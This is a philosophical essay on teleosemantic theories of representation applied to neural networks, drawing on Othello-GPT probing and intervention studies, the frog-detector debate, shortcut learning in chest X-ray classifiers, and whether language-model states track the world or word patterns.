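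Researchers usually test whether a network's internal activity carries information by trying to decode it. They record the activity on many inputs and train a second, smaller program, called a probe, to work out some fact about each input from the activity alone. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activity indicates that fact. But a powerful probe can succeed too easily. Baker and colleagues mention the retina, whose signals contain enough information to identify an object, although the brain must do much more processing before the identity is explicit. If a probe did all that processing itself, its success would be evidence more about the probe than about the retina. Researchers therefore often prefer linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, and compare the results with those from an untrained network.

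To find out whether a network uses an internal indicator, which decoding can't show, researchers change the internal state while leaving the input alone and check whether the output changes as it would if the indicated fact had changed. Neuroscientists have long done something similar by stimulating parts of the brain and spinal cord to produce twitches and blinks. Researchers have to predict a specific change in the network's output, because any large enough disturbance will change it somehow.

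A state could pass both tests and still fail Dretske's last condition, because it might have gained its influence by luck or along with something else. Developers often save copies of a network as it trains, so one can check this by measuring how well the state indicates the fact in each copy and how much it affects the output. A better test is to repeat the training with the fact made irrelevant to success and see whether the state still gains control, as in the cow and panda example.

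### Othello-GPT

The first clear case came from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing what is on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. It trained on 20 million games in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. A second model, trained without any games that began with one of the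 four possible opening moves, still almost never predicted an illegal move in those games, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the result.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent on a network with random weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found out why the linear probes had failed. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and its states track whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white were about 99 per cent accurate. So a failed probe may only mean that the researchers chose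 the wrong categories.

Li and colleagues picked a square, altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output indicated a different disc there, and let the model finish its prediction. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have stored answers for these boards, so the states that indicate the discs must be helping to determine the moves.

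Othello-GPT bears on another of Ludwig's objections to Dretske. A belief doesn't cause any one kind of behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may shout, plot or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Ludwig doubted that simple reinforcement could recruit a state for such a flexible role, and couldn't see what else could. The state that indicates an opponent's disc doesn't cause any particular move either, since its effect on which moves the network treats as legal depends on all the other discs. Gradient descent still gave it a steady role, because backpropagation calculates how each state affects the error through all the later steps of the computation. Ludwig also worried about how a state's distant subject matter could shape its role when learning responds only to what reaches the system directly. Othello-GPT, which receives the game as a list of moves, doesn't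 settle that.

The probes and interventions show what the finished model does, but they are weaker evidence of how it came to work that way. The disc states very plausibly gained their influence over its predictions because they correlate with the discs on the board, since training rewarded only predicting the next move and the discs determine which moves are legal. A useful control would be a second model trained on games where players may take any empty square. The colours of the discs would then be irrelevant to the next move, so states that indicate colour should gain little or no influence, even if a probe can find them.

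### Following a state through training

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Othello models by giving them a little further training on a new task and seeing which distinctions they carried over. A model trained to reconstruct boards often got individual discs wrong, yet its mistaken board allowed the same next moves as the real one. This result fits Dretske's last condition rather well, because the information that shaped the model's behaviour was the information that had mattered to its training. It also makes it less obvious that the states are for indicating discs, since they might instead be for indicating which moves are legal.

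*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) comes closer to observing recruitment as it happens. It compares saved copies of open language models from different stages of pre-training, using a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the internal activity of several copies into a shared set of features so that the same feature can be recognised in each. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to performance on grammatical tasks at each stage. Some features appeared and became important during training, some stayed important, and others dropped out. The method shows when a state began to matter. To apply Dretske's condition, one must also show when the state began to indicate something, and that the model came to rely on it because of what it indicated. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues on more general grounds that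 training can select states that track the world and influence what a model writes.

### When use shapes the indicator

The bird could see red before it learned to eat red pellets, but AlexNet starts with random weights and has no internal state indicating pandas for training to recruit. Dretske's account fits least well here, because training builds that state and connects it to the output during the same steps.

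In gradient descent, the change to an internal state's response to a feature depends partly on how that state affects the output. Suppose a state responds to black patches around the eyes with strength *u* and affects the "panda" output with weight *v*. For a panda picture with such patches and an error of +0.5, gradient descent changes *u* in proportion to 0.5 × *v*.

- If *v* is 0, *u* doesn't change, because the state has no influence and improving it wouldn't help.
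- If *v* is 0.25, the change is positive (0.125 times the step size), and the state responds more strongly to eye patches.
- If *v* is −0.25, the change is equally large and negative, and the state responds less to them.

So how the network already uses a state helps determine what the state comes to indicate. In Dretske's account, what a state indicates explains how it is used, but not the other way around.

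A defender of Dretske can break training into small steps. Even in an untrained network with random weights, many states correlate very slightly with pandas, because different pictures cause different activity. One training step gives such a state a little more influence on the output because of that correlation, and that influence leads the next step to strengthen the correlation. At every step, what the state already indicated explains part of the change in its influence. But the defender can't claim that the finished panda state existed before learning put it to use. This weaker version seems acceptable if the theory is meant to say where functions come from, since the state's success as an indicator still explains its influence. A real bird's visual system probably also changes somewhat while the bird learns.

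Some training does follow Dretske's order. Engineers often take a network that has already learned to recognise many things, freeze its weights, and train only a new final layer for a new task. As in the example with the four pictures, this training can only connect existing indicators to outputs, without changing the indicators themselves. Post-training of a language model may often be similar, because pre-training has already given the model internal states that correlate with many different things. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on models that had not been trained in long step-by-step reasoning. Pushing their internal activity in chosen directions at chosen moments, without changing any weights, closed up to 91 per cent of the performance gap with models that had been trained this way, while altering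 only about 12 per cent of the tokens. The result suggests that the extra training mostly taught models when to use abilities they already had.

In the experiment where Soubki and colleagues trained only the later layers of a Qwen model, the indicators also stayed fixed. They measured how often the features were active but didn't intervene on them. Repeating the experiment and intervening on each feature before and after training would show whether the features that went with right answers gained more control over the model's answers than the other features did.

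## Deciding between low loss, a proxy and the designer's intention

Imagine a network that learns to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. Nearly all the pneumonia scans in its training set come from one hospital, where technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of each picture. After training, researchers find an internal state that becomes active when the marker is there and makes the network more likely to answer "pneumonia". Suppose further tests confirm that the state gained this influence because it indicates the marker. We still wouldn't know what the state is for. There are three main candidates:

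- lowering the loss, since the state gained its influence by doing that
- tracking the marker, a proxy that went with the right answer in training
- detecting pneumonia, which is what the designers wanted

The choice matters when a healthy patient's scan has the marker and the network answers "pneumonia". The state has worked if its function is to track the marker, and failed if its function is to detect pneumonia. If its function is to lower the loss, it's hard to say whether it has worked, because nobody calculates a loss once the network is in use. Reading the marker produced right answers in training, so we can't dismiss the marker as incidental. Philosophers have argued about the same problem in frogs for more than thirty years.

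### What a frog's detector is for

A frog shoots its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this often gets it a fly, but it will also snap at an air-gun pellet. When the frog sees such an object, some state in its brain triggers the strike. Is that state for detecting flies, food, or small dark moving things?

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't decide between two descriptions of a function when both fit the same cases. Suppose the flies in the pond where a frog's ancestors lived were all small, dark and moving, and nothing else there was. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things were then equally useful to those ancestors, so we can describe the function either way. This is a problem for teleosemantics, because a function that depends on how we choose to describe it can't explain what a state represents. *The Concept of Representation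 in ML* (2026) holds that any good theory of representation in machine learning has to explain how a state can be about one thing when other things also set it off, a closely related problem that Fodor also raised.

Defenders of teleosemantics first replied that "selection for" is a causal notion, which is how Sober separates the heart's pumping from its thumping. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this doesn't help with the frog. The heart's thumping did nothing for the frog's ancestors, whereas detecting small dark things and swallowing food both helped them, because they got their food by detecting small dark things. Karen Neander gives the example of a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, so it is better nourished and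 more likely to survive. Each of these effects helped to spread the gene, so the gene was selected for all of them.

In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) describes the candidates as a ladder. The frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. Each main theory gives a reason for stopping at a particular rung.

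Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal, here the frog's system for catching prey. That system helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food where the tongue landed. So the signal represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander objects that this makes the content far too specific. A male hoverfly chases females, but his ancestors' chases led to descendants only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that the male misrepresents a female if a bat is about to eat her.

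Neander argues that the state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the detector responds to. Selection can only have favoured sensitivities that the frog's visual system had, and the system isn't sensitive to nutritional value. Neander also thinks it strange to say that a healthy frog makes an error when it snaps at a pellet, since its visual system is working as it should. One objection is that the system responds to objects only by responding to patterns of light on the retina, so by the same reasoning the state should represent those patterns. She answers that the system responded to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Bergman reports that many critics find this answer unconvincing.

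In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) relies on a part's "specific function", the most immediate effect that it is supposed to have. The heart's specific function is to pump. The heart also helps to circulate oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates, the heart hasn't malfunctioned. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog can't swallow or digest it. Papineau concludes that the frog's state represents a flying insect. He used to think there was no single right answer about what it represents, but he changed his mind because of an idea he found in Neander's own work. Bergman asks why the specific function isn't to catch insects that aren't poisonous, since the frog has no other system for avoiding the poisonous ones.

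The dispute continues. Millikan returned to it in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), and Withrington's *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) defends the claim in its title.

### The same answers for a scan classifier

All three developed their theories with animals in mind, and they lead to different answers for the X-ray network.

Neander's reasoning leads to the marker, because training can't have favoured the state for responding to the lungs if it responds to the marker and not to them. But "marker" may not describe exactly what the state responds to. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss a network that learns to make a light blink when it receives a picture of a stop sign. We can infer from its training only that it responds to some property that most of the stop-sign pictures had and most of the others lacked. The property may be too complicated to put into words.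 Changes that a person wouldn't notice can make such networks misclassify a picture, so the property evidently isn't that of being a stop sign. The state in the X-ray network may likewise respond to some pattern of pixels that markers usually produce.

On Millikan's theory, the answer depends on who or what uses the signal. The later layers of the network use it to produce an answer, and in training an answer succeeded if it matched the label. So those layers needed the signal to go with the label "pneumonia". This is close to the low-loss candidate, but not quite the same as needing the signal to go with pneumonia. A fly feeds a frog no matter what anyone thinks of the fly, whereas the loss depends entirely on the label, so if a radiologist labelled a healthy scan "pneumonia", training pushes the network towards repeating the mistake. Doctors also use the signal, and they need it to go with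 the disease. If we count them as the users, Millikan's theory gives the designers' answer. But the theory is about past successes, and a newly trained network has had none with doctors, unless developers built it by copying earlier versions that doctors had found helpful.

On Papineau's account, lowering the loss can't be the marker state's specific function. Every weight in the network contributes to lowering the loss, as every organ contributes to survival, and the marker state can do its part even when a fault elsewhere keeps the loss high. Its specific function must be narrower, perhaps getting the network to answer "pneumonia" on the scans with that label. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* proposes that weights have the function of lowering the loss. By Papineau's standard, this is like saying that the heart has the function of helping the animal reproduce, which may be true but doesn't distinguish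 the heart's function from the lungs'.

Another of Papineau's arguments suggests checking what else the network uses the marker state for. The argument concerns the kimu, imaginary creatures that the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented. A mutation lets some kimu see red and makes them like it, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the kimu's new state obviously represents red. Millikan accepts that on her theory it represents the absence of snorf. Papineau thinks the answer depends on what else the state does. If it only ever sends kimu uphill, he sees nothing wrong with saying that it represents safety from snorf. If it also helps them to find apples and avoid blood, it represents red, because red is what matters to all of these activities.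 In the same way, the marker state might affect only the answer about pneumonia, or the network might also use it for other things, such as identifying the kind of scanner that took the picture. The more uses it has, the better the case that it is for tracking the marker.

Some of the disagreement may come from asking two questions at once. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that trains its loan software using only the bank's overall financial health as feedback. The software does well, and the chief executive asks what it looks for in an application. If a human adviser answered "loans that will improve the bank's finances", we would think he was hiding his method. According to Cappelen and Dever, giving that answer for the software confuses what it detects with *why* it detects it. For the X-ray network, the marker would be what the state detects, and the lower loss would be why it does so.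 This seems right, and it means that those two candidates needn't compete, but it doesn't tell us whether the state is in error when a healthy patient's scan has the marker.

### What 50 scans can settle

Suppose 500 of 1,000 training scans show pneumonia, and a marker appears on all of those scans and no others. One classifier uses only the lungs, and another uses only the marker. Each gives a probability of 0.9 to the label it predicts. The usual loss for a scan is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label.

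- When lungs and marker always agree, both classifiers give the right label 0.9 on every scan. Each has an average loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the difference is exactly zero.
- Now replace 50 of the scans with 25 healthy ones that have a marker and 25 pneumonia ones that don't. The lung reader's loss is still 0.105. The marker reader gives the right label only 0.1 on those 50, for a loss of about 2.303 each, so its average rises to (950 × 0.105 + 50 × 2.303) / 1,000, or about 0.215.

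The difference is now 0.11, and the marker reader's loss is about twice the lung reader's. But this difference may take a while to affect training. Suppose a network starts with no preference and receives equally strong signals from the lungs and the marker, each +1 for pneumonia and −1 for health. The error is 0.5 on every scan at first. The lung signal is right on all 1,000 scans, so the average push on its weight is 0.5. The marker signal is right on 950 scans and wrong on 50, so the average push on its weight is 0.5 × (950 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.45. The lung signal gains a clear advantage only later, when most of the remaining error comes from the 50 scans where the signals disagree.

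In the original 1,000 scans, the lung reader and the marker reader were equally successful, so Fodor is right about that case if we look only at the loss. We can still inspect the network to find out which of the two it reads, and Neander would take that to settle the matter. But someone who thinks the state is for detecting pneumonia can accept the same finding and say that the network is bad at its job.

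The 50 extra scans don't settle this disagreement either. Suppose we stop training early and the network still relies on the marker. Its marker state was active on 500 scans, of which 475 showed pneumonia. If the state represents the marker, it was true all 500 times, with an average loss of 0.215. If it represents pneumonia, it was true 475 times, with a loss of 0.105 each time. Bergman cites the philosopher Manolo Martínez for the general point that the lower rungs of the ladder make a state true more often, while the higher ones make each true signal more valuable. Nothing in the training determines which of these advantages we should prefer.

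The example has a real counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (PLoS Medicine, 2018), John Zech, Eric Oermann and colleagues found that their networks often did worse at hospitals they had not trained on. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from, which helps in guessing the diagnosis if pneumonia is much more common in one system than in another. *RoentMod* (2025) describes how markers showing the patient's left side can similarly reveal the setting where the patient received care, and so the likely outcome. It adds that models trained on several diseases at once may use signs of one as a stand-in for another. A doctor might reasonably do the same, so it isn't always obvious what should count as a mere proxy.

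Newer and more general models have similar problems. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that researchers asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", which was active for pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, both signs that a doctor already suspected the patient was ill. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests whether maps of the image regions that influence a classifier can reveal its mistakes at a hospital new to it.

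Engineers call such behavior shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as the use of features that predict the target in the training data but aren't causally related to it. This definition assumes a target, which is whatever the designers wanted to detect. If the network's function were to track markers, using them wouldn't be a shortcut.

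### What the designers wanted

The simplest view is that the network is for detecting pneumonia because its designers made it for that. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind about language models. It argues that a model's proper function is the one its designers intended, which is to produce true sentences relevant to what people ask. It compares the model to a thermostat whose display reads 70.3 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat has no intentions, but its display is true because someone designed it to show the temperature. On this view, an accidental duplicate of a language model, which nobody had designed or trained on human writing, wouldn't produce truths.

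This view matches how people in a hospital would talk. They would say that a network that reads markers doesn't work, even if it had never detected pneumonia from the lungs.

But designers have few intentions about a network's internal parts. Papineau points out that to understand how a watch works, we have to work out what the watchmaker meant each part to do. Nobody meant the marker state to do anything, and the designers would have removed it if they had known about it. At most they gave a purpose to the network as a whole. Designers can also want different things, as when the engineers want accuracy and the company wants sales. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI system's purpose might instead come from whatever corresponds to survival for the system itself, or from the larger system made up of the AI and its users, but they don't choose between these.

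Selective breeding falls between design and natural selection. Suppose a farmer lets only the cows that give the most milk have calves. The cows vary, they pass on their traits, and some leave more offspring because of what their udders do, so the herd's history meets Millikan's conditions for a direct function. The farmer needn't know anything about the genes. Yet the farmer set the standard of success, and without it the cows wouldn't give far more milk than their calves can drink.

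Breeding also shows what happens when breeders select for something other than what they want. If a farmer wants healthy cows but chooses them by milk yield alone, the herd has been selected for yield, because the wish for health made no difference to which cows had calves. Similarly, engineers may want a network that detects pneumonia, but training shapes the weights by how well the network's answers match the labels. On a historical theory, then, the engineers' intention counts only so far as they managed to build it into the data and the loss. Someone who thinks the designer's intention determines a tool's function can reply that this is why history is the wrong place to look for that function.

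Cappelen and Dever borrow another intermediate case, the sniffer wasp, from the philosopher Peter Hanks. Trainers lace the explosive TNT with sugar until the wasps learn to fly towards anything that smells of TNT. The smell corresponds to the proxy, the sugar to a low loss, and the trainers' aim of finding landmines to the designers' intention. The sugar is clearly what matters to the wasp itself, because wasps needed food long before anyone trained them, and a wasp that finds only mines will starve. The X-ray network had no needs before its training. A low loss does nothing for it except leave its weights as they are, and a low loss has that effect only because people decided it should.

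The forum essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* questions whether it matters that a network's purpose came from people. Gradient descent optimised the language model, a human optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the human. If an inherited purpose didn't really belong to its holder, humans would seem to have no purposes of their own either. The essay suggests that the distinction between original and derived purposes is "chasing a ghost".

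The links in this chain differ, however, because the engineer wanted a network that detects pneumonia, whereas evolution didn't want anything. A commenter on the essay distinguishes two things people might mean by a purpose of one's own. An *original* purpose doesn't come from somebody else's purpose, while an *intrinsic* one doesn't depend on how anybody interprets the thing that has it. Human purposes can be original even though evolution produced us, because evolution had no purposes to pass on. The network's purpose of detecting pneumonia isn't original, because it comes from the engineer's. In this respect it isn't the network's own, just as keeping the room warm isn't the thermostat's own purpose.

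The marker state is different, because nobody intended it to track markers. If tracking markers is its function, that function came from the way training adjusted the network in response to its errors, and no thermostat has undergone such a process. So the function that is most plausibly the network's own is one the designers would regard as a defect. The case for calling it the network's own is still weak, because people chose what counted as an error in training.

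### Accepting more than one answer

Perhaps there is no fact about which candidate is right, and this does no harm. Dennett thinks so about simple creatures like the frog, and Bergman defends the idea at length. Bergman observes that the leading philosophers disagree about what the right answer for the frog is, as well as how to reach it. He thinks the best explanation is that what the frog's state represents is indeterminate. He compares this to the vagueness of "tall", a word that is meaningful and useful even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), he concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but he still thinks that theories of content can allow for indeterminacy.

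His view still rules out some answers. Snapping at pellets never helped a frog's ancestors, so the frog's state doesn't represent pellets on any of the theories. Likewise, the X-ray network's state can't have the function of detecting broken ribs if broken ribs were unrelated to both the labels and the markers.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, is less willing to give up on a single answer. He argues that scientists and ordinary people generally assume a mental state has one content, even when they disagree about what it is. If we allowed indeterminacy in simple animals, we would probably have to allow it in many of the unconscious states that cognitive science uses to explain human behaviour. He also rejects the compromise that the state represents every candidate at once, because no scientist would describe an insect as seeing a small, black, nutritious, fitness-enhancing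 mosquito that isn't poisonous. Bergman's argument from disagreement isn't very strong, since philosophers may disagree because some are asking what the state detects and others are asking why it does so.

The indeterminacy seems harmless for the frog, since a biologist can explain how frogs catch flies without resolving it. Whether it is harmless for the network depends on what one wants to know. A hospital can decide that it wants pneumonia detected and test whether the network does that. To predict how the network will behave at another hospital, it helps to know that it reads markers, which one can find out without deciding whether that is its function. The indeterminacy is a bigger problem for anyone who holds that training gave the network a purpose that doesn't depend on what people want from it. A purpose has to determine what would count as achieving it. If every training scan with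 a marker also showed pneumonia, the history of training doesn't determine whether success is detecting markers or detecting pneumonia, at least not without choosing between theories such as Neander's and Millikan's.

Unlike biologists, engineers can reduce the indeterminacy by changing the training history. They can add scans that show the marker without the disease, or the disease without the marker, and retrain the network until it bases its diagnosis on the lungs. But they can't use the same method to make training favour the disease over the label. To separate those two, they would need scans with wrong labels, and on those scans the wrong diagnosis gives the lower loss.

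## What the internal states of language models are for

If a radiologist mislabels a lung scan, training pushes the network towards the wrong label. Language models face a similar problem on a far larger scale. In pre-training they receive only text, and much of what people write is false, invented or about something far away. Yet some of their internal states correlate with the world as well as with words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes research in which colour words produced patterns of activity whose similarities roughly matched those between the colours themselves. In other work, probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's internal activity.

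Suppose a model has a state that corresponds to Paris being the capital of France. The same state also corresponds to the fact that people who write "the capital of France is" usually continue with "Paris". The state's function could be to track the fact about the city or the fact about the phrase. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that it tracks the phrase, and that the model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is.

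Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. If the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus may well send back something sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal to coconuts.

### Two conditions for being about the world

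Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model trained on text can still have states that are about coconuts. They don't claim that the model understands anything or has a mind. Drawing on teleosemantics, they ask whether an internal state both carries information about something in the world and got the function of doing so from a history of selection.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the first condition as the easier one. People wrote the text, and their dealings with the world left traces in it. Even the order of words can follow the order of events, as in "veni, vidi, vici". Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model could have the same kind of indirect link. Williams sees a difficulty because people so often write about absent or imaginary things that the word "coconut" is a poor sign of a coconut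 nearby. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that an appeal to history can make reference look too simple, as if it were only a chain from the model's output back through the training data to an object. But Coelho Mollo and Millière require selection as well as that chain.

For the second condition, they distinguish proximate from ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and the standard for success is entirely linguistic. An ultimate function is a broader task that the model carries out by predicting tokens, such as describing something accurately or solving a practical problem. Success at such a task can depend on what the world is like.

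These arguments, which draw on Shea's work, depend on training being a form of selection. That premise is acceptable by Shea's standard but doubtful by Garson's.

### What predicting text selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's more contested argument is that pre-training alone can sometimes give states functions that involve the world. The same fact can be expressed in many ways, so a network needs fewer parameters to track the conditions that gave rise to the sentences it has seen than to store the sentences themselves. If there are 200 countries and 50 ways of stating a country's capital, the network can store 10,000 sentences, or 200 facts and 50 sentence patterns. They argue that training will therefore favour states that track these conditions.

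This is a good reason to expect compact states, but someone who thinks the states track only words can explain the compression equally well. The 200 items could be pairings of words, such as "France" with "Paris", and they would compress the sentences exactly as much. Othello-GPT supports Coelho Mollo and Millière better, because its states tracked the colours of discs, which its training text never mentioned. But a program generated the games, no physical board existed, and the list of moves fixes the colour of every disc, so one could call the colours a complicated property of the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary writing has nothing like the strict rules of Othello, and they limit their claim to certain domains.

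They also suggest that a model can acquire temporary functions while it reads a prompt. For example, a prompt might pair several colour names with the numbers that screens use to display those colours, and the model must then supply the numbers for a new colour. There is some evidence that models handle such prompts by running a small optimisation of their own, which might select states for getting the colours right. But the numbers in the prompt are just more text, so the original question returns.

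*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together. It rejects the inference that, because tracking the world would help with prediction, training selected the states for tracking the world. An example shows the appeal of this view. If most writers in a collection of text wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia, training on that text makes "Sydney" the likelier answer, because pre-training favours the words in the text over the facts whenever they conflict.

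The reply open to Coelho Mollo and Millière is that a state can track the world as a *means* of predicting words. Someone who bets on tomorrow's headlines may do best by following the events, even though only the headlines decide the bet. Williams gives a similar example, in which a model has to write in the style of somebody with poor geography. It might start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes. So the fact that pre-training scores only text doesn't settle what every state inside the model is for. (The reply does turn the distinction between functions around, since tracking the facts is now a step towards prediction and not a task that prediction serves. "Ultimate" seems the wrong name for such a function.)

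### Telling the two kinds of state apart

The word-pattern answer is hard to avoid for a simple enough model. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* analyses a single algorithm for producing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. According to Umeå University's abstract for a talk of the same title, the algorithm is Word2Vec, an early and widely used method that adjusts the embeddings until they predict well which words appear near one another.

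Mallory's approach, like Millikan's, looks at whatever uses a representation. It leads to the view that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for states that describe and direct at the same time. A standard example is a honeybee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. On Mallory's analysis, a word's embedding describes the contexts in which the word appears, and it presumably directs the prediction of neighbouring words. Mallory adds that regular changes to an embedding correspond to regular changes in what it describes. In a well-known result with an early language model, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen". If Mallory is right, this arithmetic reflects differences in how people use these words, not differences between kings and queens.

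Word2Vec does very little computation between the embedding and the prediction. A large language model has many layers, and any of them might contain a step that tracks something other than words. Williams proposes a way to look for such a step.

Williams starts from structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among other things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Such correspondences are easy to find. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could happen to match the distances between some asteroids. Williams therefore requires that a system *exploit* the correspondence, meaning that later processing responds to the relations among the internal states and the system does better at its task when the match is closer.

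Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that when a model answers a question about Poland's capital, certain layers add a vector (a list of numbers) that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" moved its answer towards "Beijing". The intervention often worked only partly, and in 37 per cent of cases it did nothing.

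Whether models meet the second requirement depends on what their task is. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to give the likeliest next word. Williams follows Shea in using training to determine the task. Pre-training stabilised likely continuations, so a model with no further training succeeds when it produces one, even if some of its internal states track capitals as a step towards doing so.

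To test whether a model's internal states help predict text by corresponding to the world, Williams suggests using cases where word patterns and facts differ. For example, "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could alter the activity in one layer to fit either the true capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves the predictions more. If fitting the true capitals helps more in some layer, the model is using a correspondence with the world to predict text.

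Chen and colleagues came close to doing this. They pushed two models' internal activity away from the values corresponding to a city's real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming its country. But they didn't try the rival intervention on word patterns, and they scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text. The claim that pre-trained states represent co-occurrence can therefore still be tested for each state individually.

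### Marks of the prediction task

One can see that training on prediction shaped a model without knowing what any particular internal state is for. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses the training task to work out where a model is likely to go wrong, which it calls a teleological approach. It predicted that language models would be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task is decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, since the procedure is the same for any message. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was unlikely.

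McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests with a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The model did much better than earlier ones on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. It got 100 per cent of ordinary acronyms and 99.9 per cent of second-letter ones right, but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones.

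These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current ones decode ciphers. The pattern is still informative because a later stage of training greatly improved performance but left traces of the earlier stage. McCoy and colleagues conclude that one has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has been through.

However, a trace of a past task doesn't establish a present function. The human spine shows signs of its origin in four-legged animals, but its function is no longer to hold up a four-legged body. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related point about these findings that a model could use its sensitivity to word patterns as a means to some further end. The experiments are therefore good evidence that prediction shaped the models, but weak evidence that the models didn't acquire other functions later.

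### What human judges select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns post-training. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers purely by how truthful they are. A method called direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers likelier and the rejected ones less likely. For a single pair, the loss is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*)))

where *m* is the increase in the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability, minus the increase for the rejected one. (The full method multiplies *m* by a constant that controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour.) To put numbers on the example, suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and the model starts with a probability of 0.3 for "Canberra" and 0.6 for "Sydney".

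- Before any training, *m* is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.
- If training raises "Canberra" to 0.6 and lowers "Sydney" to 0.3, then *m* is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.39, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

Internal states that carry information about which city is Australia's capital help bring this change about. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, training favours these states *because* they carry that information, so they acquire the function of tracking the capital. Success now depends on which city is the capital rather than on which word usually comes next. A model that gets many facts wrong can still have states with this function.

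*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and isn't why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have meaning are separate matters, since some very simple organisms have states with meaning.

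They also discuss a model that happens to finish pre-training with exactly the weights that another model reached only after preference training. The two would behave identically, but the first would lack the functions that the second got from its judges. That is strange, though no stranger than what historical theories imply about accidental doubles. Post-training can also give a function to a state that already exists, just as Dretske's bird could already see red before it learned anything.

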